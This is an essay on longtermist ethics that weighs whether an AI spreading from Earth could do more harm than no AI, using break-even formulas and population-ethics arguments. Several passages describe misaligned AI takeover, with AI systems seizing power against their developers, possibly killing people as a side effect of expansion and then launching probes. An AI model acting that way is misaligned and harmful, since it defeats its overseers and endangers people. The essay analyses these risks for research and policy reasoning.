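# Whether spreading AI from Earth could be worse than no AI, and how to weigh that against preventing extinction

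## Why anyone doubts that spreading intelligence from Earth is good

Longtermism is the view that effects on the very distant future should weigh heavily in what people decide now. Most longtermists hope that intelligence from Earth will survive the coming centuries and spread through space, and they generally expect that whatever spreads will be artificial. Many of them work on extinction-risk reduction, which means lowering the chance that humanity dies out, for instance through a pandemic or a nuclear war. A smaller group of writers doubts that the spread would be good. An AI from Earth might fill space with suffering, or with nothing of value. It might also take room that another civilisation would have used better, or harm civilisations that already exist elsewhere. Both sides argue in terms of expected value, because the importance of these possibilities depends on how likely they are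 as well as how bad they would be.

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 200 units of harm. Its expected value is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20. Although the project will probably turn out well, it is a worse choice than an alternative worth zero. But if leaving the project alone would lead to something worth −50, the project is the better choice. Whether it is good to settle space therefore depends also on what would otherwise become of that space.

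### The longtermist case for space

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of the case in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people at a time. The number would be far higher if people were simulated on computers. Bostrom used estimates that one star could power 10⁴² computer operations per second and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷, so each star could support 10²⁵ simulated minds. Across the supercluster, that is roughly 10³⁸ lives per century.

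Bostrom argued from these figures that a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, should put safety far ahead of speed. Even the biological estimate implies that each second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives. But the delays that people can influence last years or decades, while galaxies last billions of years. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so cutting the risk that settlement never happens by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. The argument also works for other moral views that add up the good in different lives and do not heavily discount good in the far future.

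Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that nearly all the expected value of a future with humanity comes from scenarios of space settlement, because those scenarios contain nearly all the expected beings. They say the same of disvalue, so the number of beings is as strong a reason to fear a bad future as to want a good one. The 2025 essay *How to make the future better* says that almost all the resources anyone will ever use are outside the solar system. Even within the solar system, settlers could capture about a billion times as much energy as Earth receives from sunlight.

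### Why AI would do the settling

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out what it would take to settle the reachable universe, the part of space that probes leaving Earth could ever get to. Their plan relies on von Neumann probes, machines that land on an asteroid or planet and build copies of themselves from local material. They note that a ship carrying human couples, life support and a factory would also count as such a probe, but it would weigh thousands of tons and have social problems. They settled on a 30-gram replicator, including its AI and manipulator arms. They based it partly on the acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram and grows into a large tree that makes more acorns.

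The weight matters because a probe must carry the fuel that slows it down on arrival. Armstrong and Sandberg's figures imply that a probe travelling at half the speed of light with a nuclear fission rocket needs about a million kilograms at launch for every kilogram that arrives. The small replicator would therefore weigh about 30 tonnes at launch, and a crewed ship that weighs a thousand tonnes on arrival would weigh about a billion tonnes at launch. Six hours of the Sun's energy output would be enough to start settling the whole reachable universe with the small replicators.

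Nobody knows how to build a 30-gram replicator. Armstrong and Sandberg keep a 500-ton design from 1980 as an upper limit, but that design also needed an AI on board. So unless the engineering turns out very differently, what distant galaxies are used for will depend on the goals of Earth-originating AI, meaning advanced AI first built on Earth. An AI is aligned if it pursues what its makers would endorse on reflection, and misaligned otherwise. Even an aligned AI could produce a bad result, because its makers might endorse something terrible.

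### The assumption in the definition of existential risk

Bostrom calculated a number of future lives. To treat that number as an amount of good, he explicitly assumed that the lives would be worth living. He called this "a weak assumption" because people commonly think that even present human lives are worthwhile, and because a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could probably give its members at least tolerable conditions. The second reason shows only that such a civilisation would have the means to do so. Those in charge might not use them for everyone, including any animals or simulated minds in their power, and they might not be human.

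The term "existential risk" also builds in the premise that spreading intelligence from Earth is good. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines it as a risk where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A later wording, repeated in the review article *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), narrows the second half to the potential for "desirable" development, but the first half requires only that the extinction be premature. So if a civilisation from Earth would have filled a thousand galaxies with misery, its early extinction would still count as an existential catastrophe. People can define the term this way, but they are mistaken if they infer from the word "catastrophe" that preventing the event must do good.

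Even a critic of longtermist estimates can leave unquestioned the premise that humanity's future would be good. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad starts from a simple model in which every century of human existence has the same value *v* and the same extinction risk *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, or four centuries' worth at a risk of 20% per century. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth *fv*, so eliminating it gains no more than the value of one century. Thorstad concludes that people who think the risk is high today can best defend astronomical estimates by supposing that it will soon fall to a very low level, and he finds little support for that. He disagrees with longtermists about how large the benefit of reducing the risk is. If *v* were negative, every result in the simple model would have the same magnitude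 but the opposite sign.

Some people doubted that spreading intelligence from Earth would be good long before anyone modeled the question. The novelist C. S. Lewis hoped that humanity would never escape from Earth "to spread its iniquity elsewhere". Brian Tomasik quotes that line at the start of *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), a Center on Long-Term Risk essay that set out the doubt systematically. He put the chance that space settlement by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it prevents at about 70%. As he notes, the figure leaves out happiness. It matters most to someone with a suffering-focused view, which gives preventing suffering more weight than creating happiness. Tomasik also asked whether a rogue AI might settle space instead of humans, and whether aliens would do so if Earth's settlers did not. He did not want people focused on reducing suffering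 to fight supporters of space settlement, because he thought they had little chance of winning and could gain more by accepting settlement in exchange for stronger safeguards against suffering. Writers now call the outcomes he feared s-risks, meaning risks of suffering on a scale far beyond anything in Earth's history.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz reached the opposite conclusion on the same question. They judged that efforts to reduce extinction risk are positive in expectation on most consequentialist views, though only neutral on some. They also dropped the assumption that space stays empty without humans.

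### Why an AI takeover is different from extinction

If a pandemic killed everyone tomorrow, no intelligence from Earth would reach the stars unless another species evolved to do it millions of years later. A takeover by misaligned AI, in which AI systems seize effectively all power against their developers' intentions, could leave many people alive. But even if it killed everyone, the AI systems could still send many probes into space.

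In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would lead to human extinction in about 25% of cases and would kill about half of all living people in expectation. Greenblatt thinks an AI with full power and no reason at all to spare humans would kill them, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But sparing them would probably take well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach, so a very slight motive might be enough. One commenter thought even a slight motive was unlikely, with a probability of no more than 10 to 15%. These are all personal guesses, and they make little difference to how distant space would be used, because the AI would control nearly all the resources there whether it kept everyone alive or no one.

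Gregory Lewis (2015) argued in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* that hostile AI can't explain why the sky looks empty, because an AI that removed its makers could still spread through space itself. The Great Filter is whatever step prevents most planets from producing a civilisation that others could see from far away. If hostile AI were that step, many civilisations would have ended by building one, and astronomers should see those AIs expanding. The argument depends on the AIs wanting to expand, and Redwood Research allows that some might not, at least not quickly.

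Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe is awkward to apply to an AI takeover, because a misaligned AI is arguably Earth-originating intelligent life itself. If it is, a takeover that kills every human does not annihilate such life, and is an existential catastrophe only if the AI wastes the potential that remains. To know whether it would, we have to judge what the AI would do with that potential.

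### Four outcomes and three ways to change the odds

For any distant region of space there are four outcomes to compare:

- An aligned AI from Earth spreads there and uses the resources, with or without humans alongside it.
- A misaligned AI from Earth spreads there and uses them.
- Another space-faring civilisation takes the region. Such a civilisation, biological or artificial, settles and uses resources far beyond its home star.
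- The region stays empty.

Different regions of space may have different fates, and a civilisation from elsewhere might reach some of them first. Bostrom acknowledged in a footnote that the larger the region, the less sure we can be that nobody else will have settled it before Earth's probes arrive. His main calculation still compares worthwhile lives with empty space. It omits the other two of the four outcomes, which are the source of most doubts about spreading.

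William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), distinguishes between raising the chance that we survive and making the future better if we do. He supposes an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe, followed by a future 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing all risk of catastrophe would then add 0.2 × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. MacAskill concedes that the second task may be much harder. His arithmetic also treats extinction and misaligned takeover alike, as futures worth roughly zero. This suits his purpose of comparing good futures with better ones, but it hides the difference between a dead Earth and an Earth that sends out misaligned probes.

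Once we restore that difference, we can distinguish three actions. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an aligned AI spreads from Earth, a 30% chance that a misaligned AI does, and a 40% chance that nothing does. The table shows what happens when each kind of work shifts two percentage points of probability. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Aligned AI spreads | Misaligned AI spreads | Nothing from Earth spreads |
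|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Making it likelier that anything from Earth spreads, e.g. by preventing a pandemic | 31% | 31% | 38% |
| Making what spreads likelier to be good, e.g. by alignment research | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| Making a misaligned AI less likely to spread, e.g. by keeping it from launching probes | 30% | 28% | 42% |

The last column covers both empty space and space taken by other civilisations, in proportions that depend on which others exist. Preventing the pandemic is the only work in the table that makes the spread of a misaligned AI more likely. Someone who expects such an AI to do great harm can therefore be unsure whether the long-run effect of preventing the pandemic is good, and still welcome alignment research. They will probably also want to stop a misaligned AI from launching probes, unless the civilisations that would take the space instead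 are worse.

Actual projects rarely fit only one row. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that work against extinction often also prevents smaller catastrophes and helps countries cooperate. A treaty on engineered pathogens might keep humanity alive and also mean that calmer governments are in charge when somebody builds the AI that spreads from Earth.

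## The condition under which the expected value turns negative

Preventing a pandemic moves some probability away from the outcome in which nothing spreads from Earth, and towards the two outcomes in which an AI does. To see whether that is an improvement, take one stretch of space that an AI from Earth would settle, and compare what becomes of it with and without that AI. The comparison needs five quantities:

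- *q*, the chance of alignment: the probability that Earth-originating AI is aligned, given that it spreads.
- *G*, the value that an aligned AI from Earth would produce from the region's resources.
- *M*, the value that a misaligned AI from Earth would produce from them.
- *O*, the value that another civilisation would produce from them.
- *r*, the replacement share: the fraction of the region that others would eventually take if Earth's AI never came. (Thorstad's *r*, an extinction risk, is a different quantity.)

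Empty space counts as zero, and *G*, *M* and *O* can each be positive or negative. If Earth's AI spreads to the region, the expected value is *qG* + (1 − *q*)*M*. If it doesn't, others take the fraction *r* and produce *rO*, while the rest stays empty. The gain from having Earth's AI spread there is the difference:

*qG* + (1 − *q*)*M* − *rO*

Raising the probability of spreading by one percentage point is worth a hundredth of this. For now, we can leave out the one other term in the full sum, which covers the effects of Earth's AI on civilisations outside the region.

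Lukas Finnveden reached the same expression in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (2019), with a single average value for Earth-originating intelligence in place of *G* and *M*. Finnveden also multiplied it by the volume of space that Earth's settlers would get, which changes how much is at stake but can't turn a gain into a loss.

*O* is the value of whatever another civilisation turns into, including any AI that it loses control of. Suppose half of these civilisations do as well as an aligned AI from Earth, and the other half lose control to an AI that produces nothing of value. Then *O* is half of *G*. The replacement share includes any later civilisation from Earth, so it depends on how humanity ends. A pandemic would leave other animals that might evolve intelligence, but a nanotechnology disaster might leave none. An AI that killed everyone but never spread from Earth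 would also leave the region to others, so it does not count towards *M*. Finally, *q* should describe the particular futures that the work saves. If governments narrowly avoid a nuclear war and then build advanced AI in a panic, the chance of alignment in that future could be well below the average.

### The break-even chance of alignment

Setting the expression to zero gives *q*(*G* − *M*) = *rO* − *M*. As long as an aligned AI is better than a misaligned one, we can divide by *G* − *M* to get the break-even chance of alignment:

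*q*\* = (*rO* − *M*)/(*G* − *M*)

The numerator is how much better the region does without Earth's AI than with a misaligned one, and the denominator is how much better it does with an aligned AI than with a misaligned one. On a scale where the misaligned AI is at 0 and the aligned AI is at 1, *q*\* is therefore the value of the region without Earth's AI. When the chance of alignment is below *q*\*, making Earth's AI more likely to spread does more harm than good in expectation. If *q*\* is below zero, even an AI that is certain to be misaligned is better than no AI from Earth. If *q*\* is above one, others would use the region so well that taking it from them would be worse even if Earth's AI were certain to be aligned.

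Only the ratios between the values matter, so we can set *G* to 1. The table also sets *O* to 0.5 and shows the break-even chance for several values of *M* and *r*.

| | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *M* = 0.25 (misaligned AI does some good) | below 0 | below 0 | 0.23 |
| *M* = 0 (misaligned AI produces nothing of value) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| *M* = −0.1 (misaligned AI does slight harm) | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
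| *M* = −1 (misaligned AI does as much harm as an aligned one does good) | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured how much good or harm any of these civilisations would do, and the share of 0.3 is invented. The share of 0.84 is the best guess in *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*. It applies only to people who accept evidential decision theory, which counts what an act is evidence for as well as what it causes.

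If *M* is zero and the space would otherwise stay empty, the break-even chance of alignment is zero, so any chance above that is enough. This is close to the usual longtermist assumption. But with a replacement share of 0.84, the same person needs a 42% chance of alignment to break even. In the invented example at the end of the previous section, aligned and misaligned AI were equally likely (*q* = 0.5). With *M* at zero, the gain per unit of space is then 0.5 − 0.42 = 0.08. If *O* were 0.6 instead of 0.5, the gain would become a very small loss. The sign can therefore depend on differences in the inputs that are far smaller than anyone's uncertainty about them.

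Multiplying a best guess for *r* by a best guess for *O* can also give the wrong answer if the two are correlated. Suppose two kinds of universe are equally likely. In a crowded one, others would take the whole region but waste most of it on rivalry, so *r* is 1 and *O* is 0.2. In a sparse one, *r* is 0.2 and *O* is 0.8. The product is 0.2 in the first case and 0.16 in the second, which averages 0.18. Multiplying the average *r* (0.6) by the average *O* (0.5) instead gives 0.30, which makes spreading look worse than it is.

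### Three routes to a negative answer

Even if there are no other civilisations, the expected value can turn negative because the AI's own future is bad. This happens when *qG* + (1 − *q*)*M* is below zero, where *q* is the chance that the AI is aligned, *G* is the value of the future if it is, and *M* is the value if it isn't. Misalignment doesn't have to be likely. If the chance of alignment is 80% and a misaligned AI does five times as much harm as an aligned one does good, the sum is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2. Some people think that even an aligned AI would cause more suffering than its happiness could make up for. For them *G* is negative, and the sum can be negative at any chance of alignment.

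The second route is displacement, in which Earth's AI takes space that others would have used better. The expected value can then be negative even if nobody suffers, because good lives that others would have created are lost. For example, a misaligned AI might fill the region with machinery that feels nothing, an aligned AI might fill it with happy lives, and another civilisation might create half as much happiness as the aligned AI. If the chance of alignment is 0.3 and the replacement share is 0.84, the expected gain is 0.3 − (0.84 × 0.5) = −0.12.

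A forum post, *Alien colonization of Earth's impact*, illustrates the mechanism. Suppose there is one advanced civilisation for every hundred galaxies, and each can reach its neighbours' galaxies as well as its own. If a nanotechnology or biotechnology disaster wipes out humanity, a neighbour may eventually settle the hundred galaxies that humanity would have had and do something worthwhile with them. If a rogue AI wipes out humanity instead, it will probably take those galaxies and keep the neighbours out. One commenter applied Finnveden's finding that other civilisations would take about 70% of the space in humanity's absence. If aliens are as good as humans and the AI's future is worth nothing, extinction without a rogue AI loses 30% of the value, while a rogue AI loses all of it. Preventing the rogue AI would then be about three times as good as preventing the other kind of extinction.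 *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI* likewise concludes that an AI that seemed merely worthless is harmful if others would have made good use of the space.

The post argues that aliens might produce good outcomes because human values such as fun and learning helped our ancestors survive, so they may have evolved elsewhere too. That is a reason to prefer aliens to a rogue AI, but it doesn't show that they are better than whatever would spread from Earth if humanity survived, because Earth's AI might be aligned and aliens might lose control of theirs. If other civilisations had the same chance of alignment as ours and the same values for success and failure, *O* would equal *qG* + (1 − *q*)*M*, and the gain would be (1 − *r*) times that amount. A replacement share of 0.84 would cut the gain by 84% but could not make it negative. Displacement turns a good future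 into a net loss only if the value others would produce is, on average, more than 1/*r* times the value Earth's AI would produce.

Displacement can also count in favour of spreading. Finnveden considered several cases with a replacement share of 0.64. If others would do as much good with the space as Earth's settlers, preventing extinction is worth 36% of what it would be worth if nobody else mattered. If they would do half as much good, it is worth about 70%. If they would do as much harm as Earth's settlers would do good, it is worth 164%, because the settlers would both do good and keep the others out.

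The third route is harm to civilisations elsewhere, which the formula has left out so far. The comparison assumes that whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it and that neighbours have no further effect on each other. Finnveden notes that without that assumption, civilisations could fight over space others have already settled, or they could trade. The effect might be good if, for example, a civilisation from Earth paid a neighbour that experiments on minds to use some equivalent of anaesthetic. An aligned AI might trade where a misaligned one would attack, so it makes sense to add the effect on others to *G* and *M* separately. If either AI would do 0.1 units of harm to others for each unit of space, the break-even chance in the case with *M* = 0 and *r* = 0.84 rises from 0.42 to 0.52.

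### When settlement from Earth looks bad but others might be worse

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that expecting harm from Earth's settlers isn't enough to conclude that preventing extinction is bad. They imagine two people, Ana, who thinks that space settlement by humans or their descendants would be bad overall, and Chris, who thinks it would be good. Both have reason to think that other civilisations would do worse by Ana's and Chris's own values, since what people value on reflection probably depends partly on human culture and the human brain. Ana should therefore become less opposed to preventing extinction, because she would consider other civilisations even worse than humans. Chris can't tell whether his support for preventing extinction should grow or shrink, because he has an extra reason to prevent it if others would do harm, but less reason than he thought if they would merely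 do less good.

The article's footnotes give the arithmetic, which is easier to follow with invented numbers. Ana expects settlement from Earth to produce 40 units of value and 60 of disvalue, a net of −20. Chris expects 60 of value and 40 of disvalue, a net of +20. Suppose both believe that another civilisation would also produce 100 units in total, but with a ratio of value to disvalue two-thirds as high as the one they each expect from Earth. Chris's ratio falls from 1.5 to 1, so he expects 50 units of each and a net of zero. Ana's falls from 0.67 to 0.44, so she expects about 31 of value and 69 of disvalue, a net of about −38. Chris has no reason to change his mind, but Ana now has to compare −20 with an alternative that might be nearly twice as bad.

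But the alternative occurs only if another civilisation arrives. If the chance of that is 30%, the expected value of extinction is −11.5, which Ana would still prefer to −20. If the chance is 80%, the expected value is about −31, and she should want to prevent extinction.

The general condition is short. Let the harm from human settlement be one unit, let others do *x* times as much, and let *p* be the chance that they come. Preventing extinction replaces an expected harm of *px* with a harm of 1. It is an improvement only if *px* > 1, which is to say:

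*x* > 1/*p*

Believing that humans are the lesser evil is not enough for Ana. Others have to be more than 3.3 times as bad as humans if *p* = 0.3, and more than 1.25 times as bad if *p* = 0.8. Her numbers make them about 1.9 times as bad, which meets only the second condition.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also acknowledge that other civilisations might produce less of everything Ana cares about, because alien goals might have little to do with human ideas of good or bad. If the other civilisation produced only 50 units in total, Ana would put its net value at −19, slightly better than settlement from Earth, so no probability of its coming would be high enough to make her want to prevent extinction. The possibility of others would still make extinction look worse to her than it would if the universe were otherwise empty, as the article claims.

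The real threshold is higher than 1/*p*, because others would probably arrive later and take less. The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so civilisations that set out later can't travel as far. Stars also burn their fuel whether or not anyone is using it, and the article that gives the share of 0.84 lists this decay of resources as a reason its estimate may be too high. Brauner and Grosse-Holz allow for the smaller area by scaling *p* down. If any others who came would get only half as much out of the region as Earth's settlers would have had available, the threshold would double, to 6.7 for *p* = 0.3 and 2.5 for *p* = 0.8.

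The replacement share, *r*, is the chance that others come multiplied by the fraction they would take, so the stricter condition is *x* > 1/*r*. Finnveden gives a threshold of 1.4 for people who expect harm from both humans and aliens. That corresponds to a share of about 0.7, but the share of 0.64 in the same article gives a threshold of about 1.6. A share of 0.84 would give about 1.2.

Humans might not stay in control of settlement from Earth, which weakens Ana's reason for preferring it. In an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Brian Tomasik supposed, for the sake of argument, that settlement guided by human values would cause 0.5 units of suffering and settlement by aliens would cause 1 unit. Settlement from Earth is then better if the chance that aliens would come instead is above 50%. But if there is a 50% chance that a rogue AI or some other uncaring force takes control of Earth's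 settlement and does as much harm as the aliens would, the expected harm rises to 0.75 units, and the chance of aliens coming has to be above 75%. Tomasik suspected that the chance of losing control was higher than 50%, and he found it hard to be more than 75% sure that aliens would come.

If Earth's settlers and aliens were equally likely to lose control to a rogue AI, the condition would be no easier to meet than it was at the start, even if the rogue AI were harmless. The expected harm would be 0.25 units from Earth and 0.5 from aliens, so the chance that aliens come would still have to be above 50%. The condition would be harder to meet if rogue AIs were much worse than aliens. If a rogue AI from either side caused 10 units of harm, most of the expected harm would come from losing control. Earth's settlers would then be only slightly better than aliens on average, so the chance that aliens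 come would have to exceed 95%.

Tomasik's first set of numbers also fits the break-even formula, with *G* = −0.5 and both *M* and *O* equal to −1. The break-even chance of alignment is then 2(1 − *r*). At a replacement share of 0.5 it is 1, so even a certainly aligned AI only breaks even. At 0.75 it is 0.5, and at 0.84 it is 0.32. A larger replacement share makes settlement from Earth easier to justify if others would do harm, but it had the opposite effect in the earlier table, where others do good. These results assume that human-guided settlement is the less harmful kind. Tomasik was also unsure of that, because minds descended from ours might be more capable of what we recognise as suffering than anything aliens would build.

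## Choosing how suffering and happiness count

Two people can agree on every fact about a settled galaxy and still disagree about whether it was good to settle it. Suppose both expect 20 units of happiness there for every unit of suffering. One thinks a unit of happiness makes up for a unit of suffering, and values the galaxy at 20 − 1 = 19. The other thinks suffering matters 30 times as much, and values it at 20 − 30 = −10. Whether *G*, *M* and *O* are positive or negative therefore depends on which moral standard someone chooses.

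### From equal weight to extra weight

The simplest standard is the total view, which adds up everyone's well-being and gives suffering no more weight than an equal amount of happiness. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume a version of it in much of their article. They accept that people who care far more about preventing suffering than about creating happiness might reject space settlement, even if the future had a much better balance of happiness to suffering than the present, because settlement would multiply the total amount of suffering.

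If suffering has weight *w*, a future with 20 units of happiness and 1 of suffering is worth 20 − *w*, which is negative when *w* is above 20. The table applies the break-even formula from the previous section to three invented outcomes, with a replacement share of 0.5. An aligned AI produces 20 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, a misaligned AI produces no happiness and 1 of suffering, and another civilisation produces 10 of happiness and 1 of suffering.

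| Weight on suffering | *G* | *M* | *O* | Break-even chance of alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | −1 | 9 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 10 | −10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 25 | −5 | −25 | −15 | 0.88 |
| 40 | −20 | −40 | −30 | above 1 |

At a weight of 25, even an aligned AI leaves the region worse than empty. That is still better than the alternative, in which others take half the region and produce −7.5. In this example, an AI that is certain to be aligned does more harm than good only if the weight exceeds 30.

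A weight of 25 is hard to interpret unless we say how we measure units of suffering and happiness. If we define a unit of suffering as the amount people would accept in exchange for a unit of happiness, their choices already set the weight at one. Anyone defending a higher weight then has to argue that people make these trades badly, or that a trade acceptable within one person's life is not acceptable between different people.

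A standard also has to specify how much each kind of being counts. Brauner and Grosse-Holz built a rough model of a settled future with humans and animals much like today's. The result is positive if beings count in proportion to their number of neurons, and negative if they count in proportion to its square root.

### The Very Repugnant Conclusion

The best-known objection to the total view is that it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. In *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, Arrhenius describes this as the claim that for any population of people with very high welfare, a large enough population in which everyone has very low positive welfare would be better. Arrhenius also described a worse case, the Very Repugnant Conclusion, in which the better world contains a vast number of people who experience only suffering.

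Some invented numbers show how it arises. World 1 has ten billion people, each with a welfare of 100, for a total of 10¹². World 2 has a hundred billion people in agony at −100 each, for a total of −10¹³. It also has another group whose lives are barely worth living, at 0.01 each. If that group has more than 1.1 × 10¹⁵ members, World 2 has the higher total. Bostrom estimated that the Virgo Supercluster could support 10³⁸ simulated lives per century, so a group of that size would be small in a settled universe.

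Giving suffering extra weight doesn't remove the problem, because a large enough group of barely happy people can still outweigh the suffering at any finite weight. If suffering counts ten times as much, the group needs about 10¹⁶ members instead of 10¹⁵.

People who reject this result can appeal to the Perfection Dominance Principle. Under this principle, a world where nobody experiences anything bad and everyone's life is as good as you like is never worse than a world with arbitrarily many beings who experience only terrible suffering, no matter who else lives in the second world. The total view violates this principle, as does any view that gives suffering a finite weight. Views that value knowledge, beauty or virtue instead of happiness also violate it if enough of these goods can outweigh the suffering.

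The principle compares two inhabited worlds, whereas extinction might leave empty space. But the principle also bears on extinction if we simply add up the value of lives. If some mixture of bliss and torture were better than nothing, enough copies of it would be better than any given perfect world, which contradicts the principle. So someone who adds up value this way and accepts the principle must hold that no amount of bliss makes up for torture.

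People who don't simply add up happiness and suffering can avoid that conclusion. For example, extra happiness might count for less and less, never totaling more than 1,000 units, while suffering always counts in full. A planet with 20 units of happiness and 1 of suffering is then worth about 19, but 2,000 such planets are worth at most 1,000 − 2,000 = −1,000. On a view like this, the same kind of life that is good on Earth can be terrible if it spreads across a galaxy.

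### Suffering that nothing can outweigh

A lexical view ranks outcomes by the most important consideration and uses the others only to break ties. If that consideration is extreme suffering, no ratio of happiness to suffering can make a future containing it better than an empty one. In *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering*, Vinding argues for giving priority to those who are, or will be, in extreme suffering.

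Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, shows that a lexical view follows from premises that many people would accept one at a time. He assumes that we can rank any two populations, that the rankings are transitive, and that people whom a choice doesn't affect make no difference to it. He then adds two claims:

- Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
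- However many happy lives we add to the world, adding enough lives that are not worth living alongside them makes the result worse than adding nobody.

The claim about tortured lives implies a stronger one, that a single tortured life is worse than any number of lives that are only just bad. Suppose instead that one tortured life were no worse than, say, a thousand mildly bad lives. Then ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten trillion mildly bad ones, and the same would hold for any other number of tortured lives, which contradicts the original claim. Now add any number of blissful lives to the world. By the other claim, adding enough mildly bad lives along with them would make the world worse overall. One tortured life is worse than all of those mildly bad lives, so adding it with the blissful lives would also make the world worse.

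Mogensen doesn't endorse the conclusion. He thinks its worst drawback is that it seems to make human extinction desirable, since somebody in the future will almost certainly live a life that bad. Giving up the assumption that we can rank any two populations helps only a little, because the argument still shows that some number of tortured lives is too many. If that number is ten billion and we expect 10²⁸ future people, each person's chance of such a life must be below one in 10¹⁸ to keep the expected number below ten billion.

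He sees more promise in rejecting one of the two added claims. Someone could hold that enough mildly bad lives are worse than ten billion lives of agony, as the total view implies, or that some lives are so good that they justify any number of lives that are only just bad. The second option might also make it possible to hold that the world is good now, because most animals are small and short-lived, and their lives may be at worst slightly bad.

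Even under a lexical view, settlement from Earth can be the lesser evil if we expect more tortured lives without it, as it could be for Ana in the previous section.

### What the lexical view costs

One objection starts from the view, held by some philosophers, that a person is only a series of connected experiences. If so, it should not matter much whether one being suffers a great deal or many beings suffer a little each. The intuition behind Perfection Dominance then seems to imply that a world of enormous bliss in which countless beings each feel one pinprick is worse than a smaller perfect world. Few people believe that. Defenders of lexical views answer that only suffering above some threshold of intensity has priority, so no number of pinpricks adds up to torture. They then have to explain why suffering just above the threshold matters so much more than suffering just below it. They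 also have to say how to handle risk, because if any chance of one tortured life outweighs any certain benefit, almost every action that affects the future becomes unacceptable.

Another objection is that people who find the Very Repugnant Conclusion intolerable are neglecting scope. Nobody can picture 10¹⁵ slightly happy lives, so the good in World 2 might feel smaller than it is. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) replies to this objection. The worry is fair, but the agony of a hundred billion people might also feel smaller than it is, for the same reason.

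Defenders of suffering-focused views have their own list of biases that may lead people to reject those views. Evolution favours creatures that think life is worth living whatever it is like, and a culture that discouraged having children would tend to disappear. Most everyday pleasures also relieve or prevent some discomfort, so we may overrate how much pleasure is worth on its own. It is unpleasant to think that one's parents did harm by having a child, and people who say so may seem ungrateful. Status quo bias also plays a part, since few people would think it wrong to leave Earth without humans if it had none. The biases on both lists give some reason to distrust intuitions on both sides, but they don't show how far to correct them.

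The thought experiment most often used to support lexical views is Ursula Le Guin's story of Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one imprisoned child. Some citizens leave when they find out. Mogensen thinks readers sympathise with them because the city wrongs the child by using it, so the story may not concern the value of outcomes. When he imagines instead that the child lives in a distant country, and that rescuing it would require destroying the happiness of Omelas, he no longer has the same reaction.

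Every view on the other side has drawbacks too. In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, Greaves and Ord point to a series of impossibility theorems, several of them by Arrhenius, which imply that anyone who avoids the Repugnant Conclusion has to accept something else that seems wrong. One of Arrhenius's theorems shows that five principles, each hard to deny, can't all be true. The total view violates one of them and suffering-focused views violate another.

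Critical-level views are an example. On these views, a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above some level, such as 3. This avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, because a life with a welfare of 2 is worth living but counts as −1. But adding a billion people in agony at −100 counts as −103 billion, so adding 104 billion people with mildly good lives at 2 would be worse. A critical level can also make *G* negative in a future without suffering, if its lives are only mildly good.

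A forum post, *The Very Repugnant Conclusion*, advises people whose theory contradicts their moral judgements to enrich the theory rather than distort the judgements to fit it. But the impossibility theorems show that some of the judgements have to be given up, so enriching the theory can't preserve them all.

### Existing people and the survival of humanity

Someone could try to avoid these questions by adopting a person-affecting view, which counts only people who already exist or who will exist whatever we do. The philosopher Jan Narveson expressed the idea as being "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Nearly everyone who would live in a distant galaxy is a possible future person, so on the strictest versions *G*, *M* and *O* all shrink to almost nothing. Preventing a pandemic or an AI takeover is then good because it saves the people who would die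 in it, and what the AI would do in space hardly matters.

The strict versions are also indifferent to creating people who will be tortured, which very few people can accept. The usual fix is an asymmetry, under which creating miserable lives is bad but creating happy ones is not good. This brings back the problem in a harsher form, because happy lives then add nothing to *G*, and any future with some miserable lives has a negative value, however good the rest of it is. In practice, the asymmetry is close to the strongest suffering-focused views.

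Other people value humanity itself, or what it achieves. Mogensen cites the philosophers Samuel Scheffler and Johann Frick, who argue that we have reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on adding up welfare. Toby Ord appeals to a partnership between generations, which we would betray if we let our inheritance come to nothing. Critics reply that the duties of a partnership can be too demanding, and that we may owe more to the victims of past atrocities than to the ancestors who hoped humanity would go on.

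In the break-even formula, such a value would mostly raise *G*, and it would raise *M* only if a misaligned AI kept humans or their culture alive. It probably wouldn't grow in proportion to the number of galaxies, since a single planet could preserve the species and its art. It could therefore be a strong reason to prevent extinction but a weak reason to fill the universe. Its effect on *O* depends on whether we value science and art wherever they occur or only human achievements, since only the first view gives us a reason to leave room for other civilisations.

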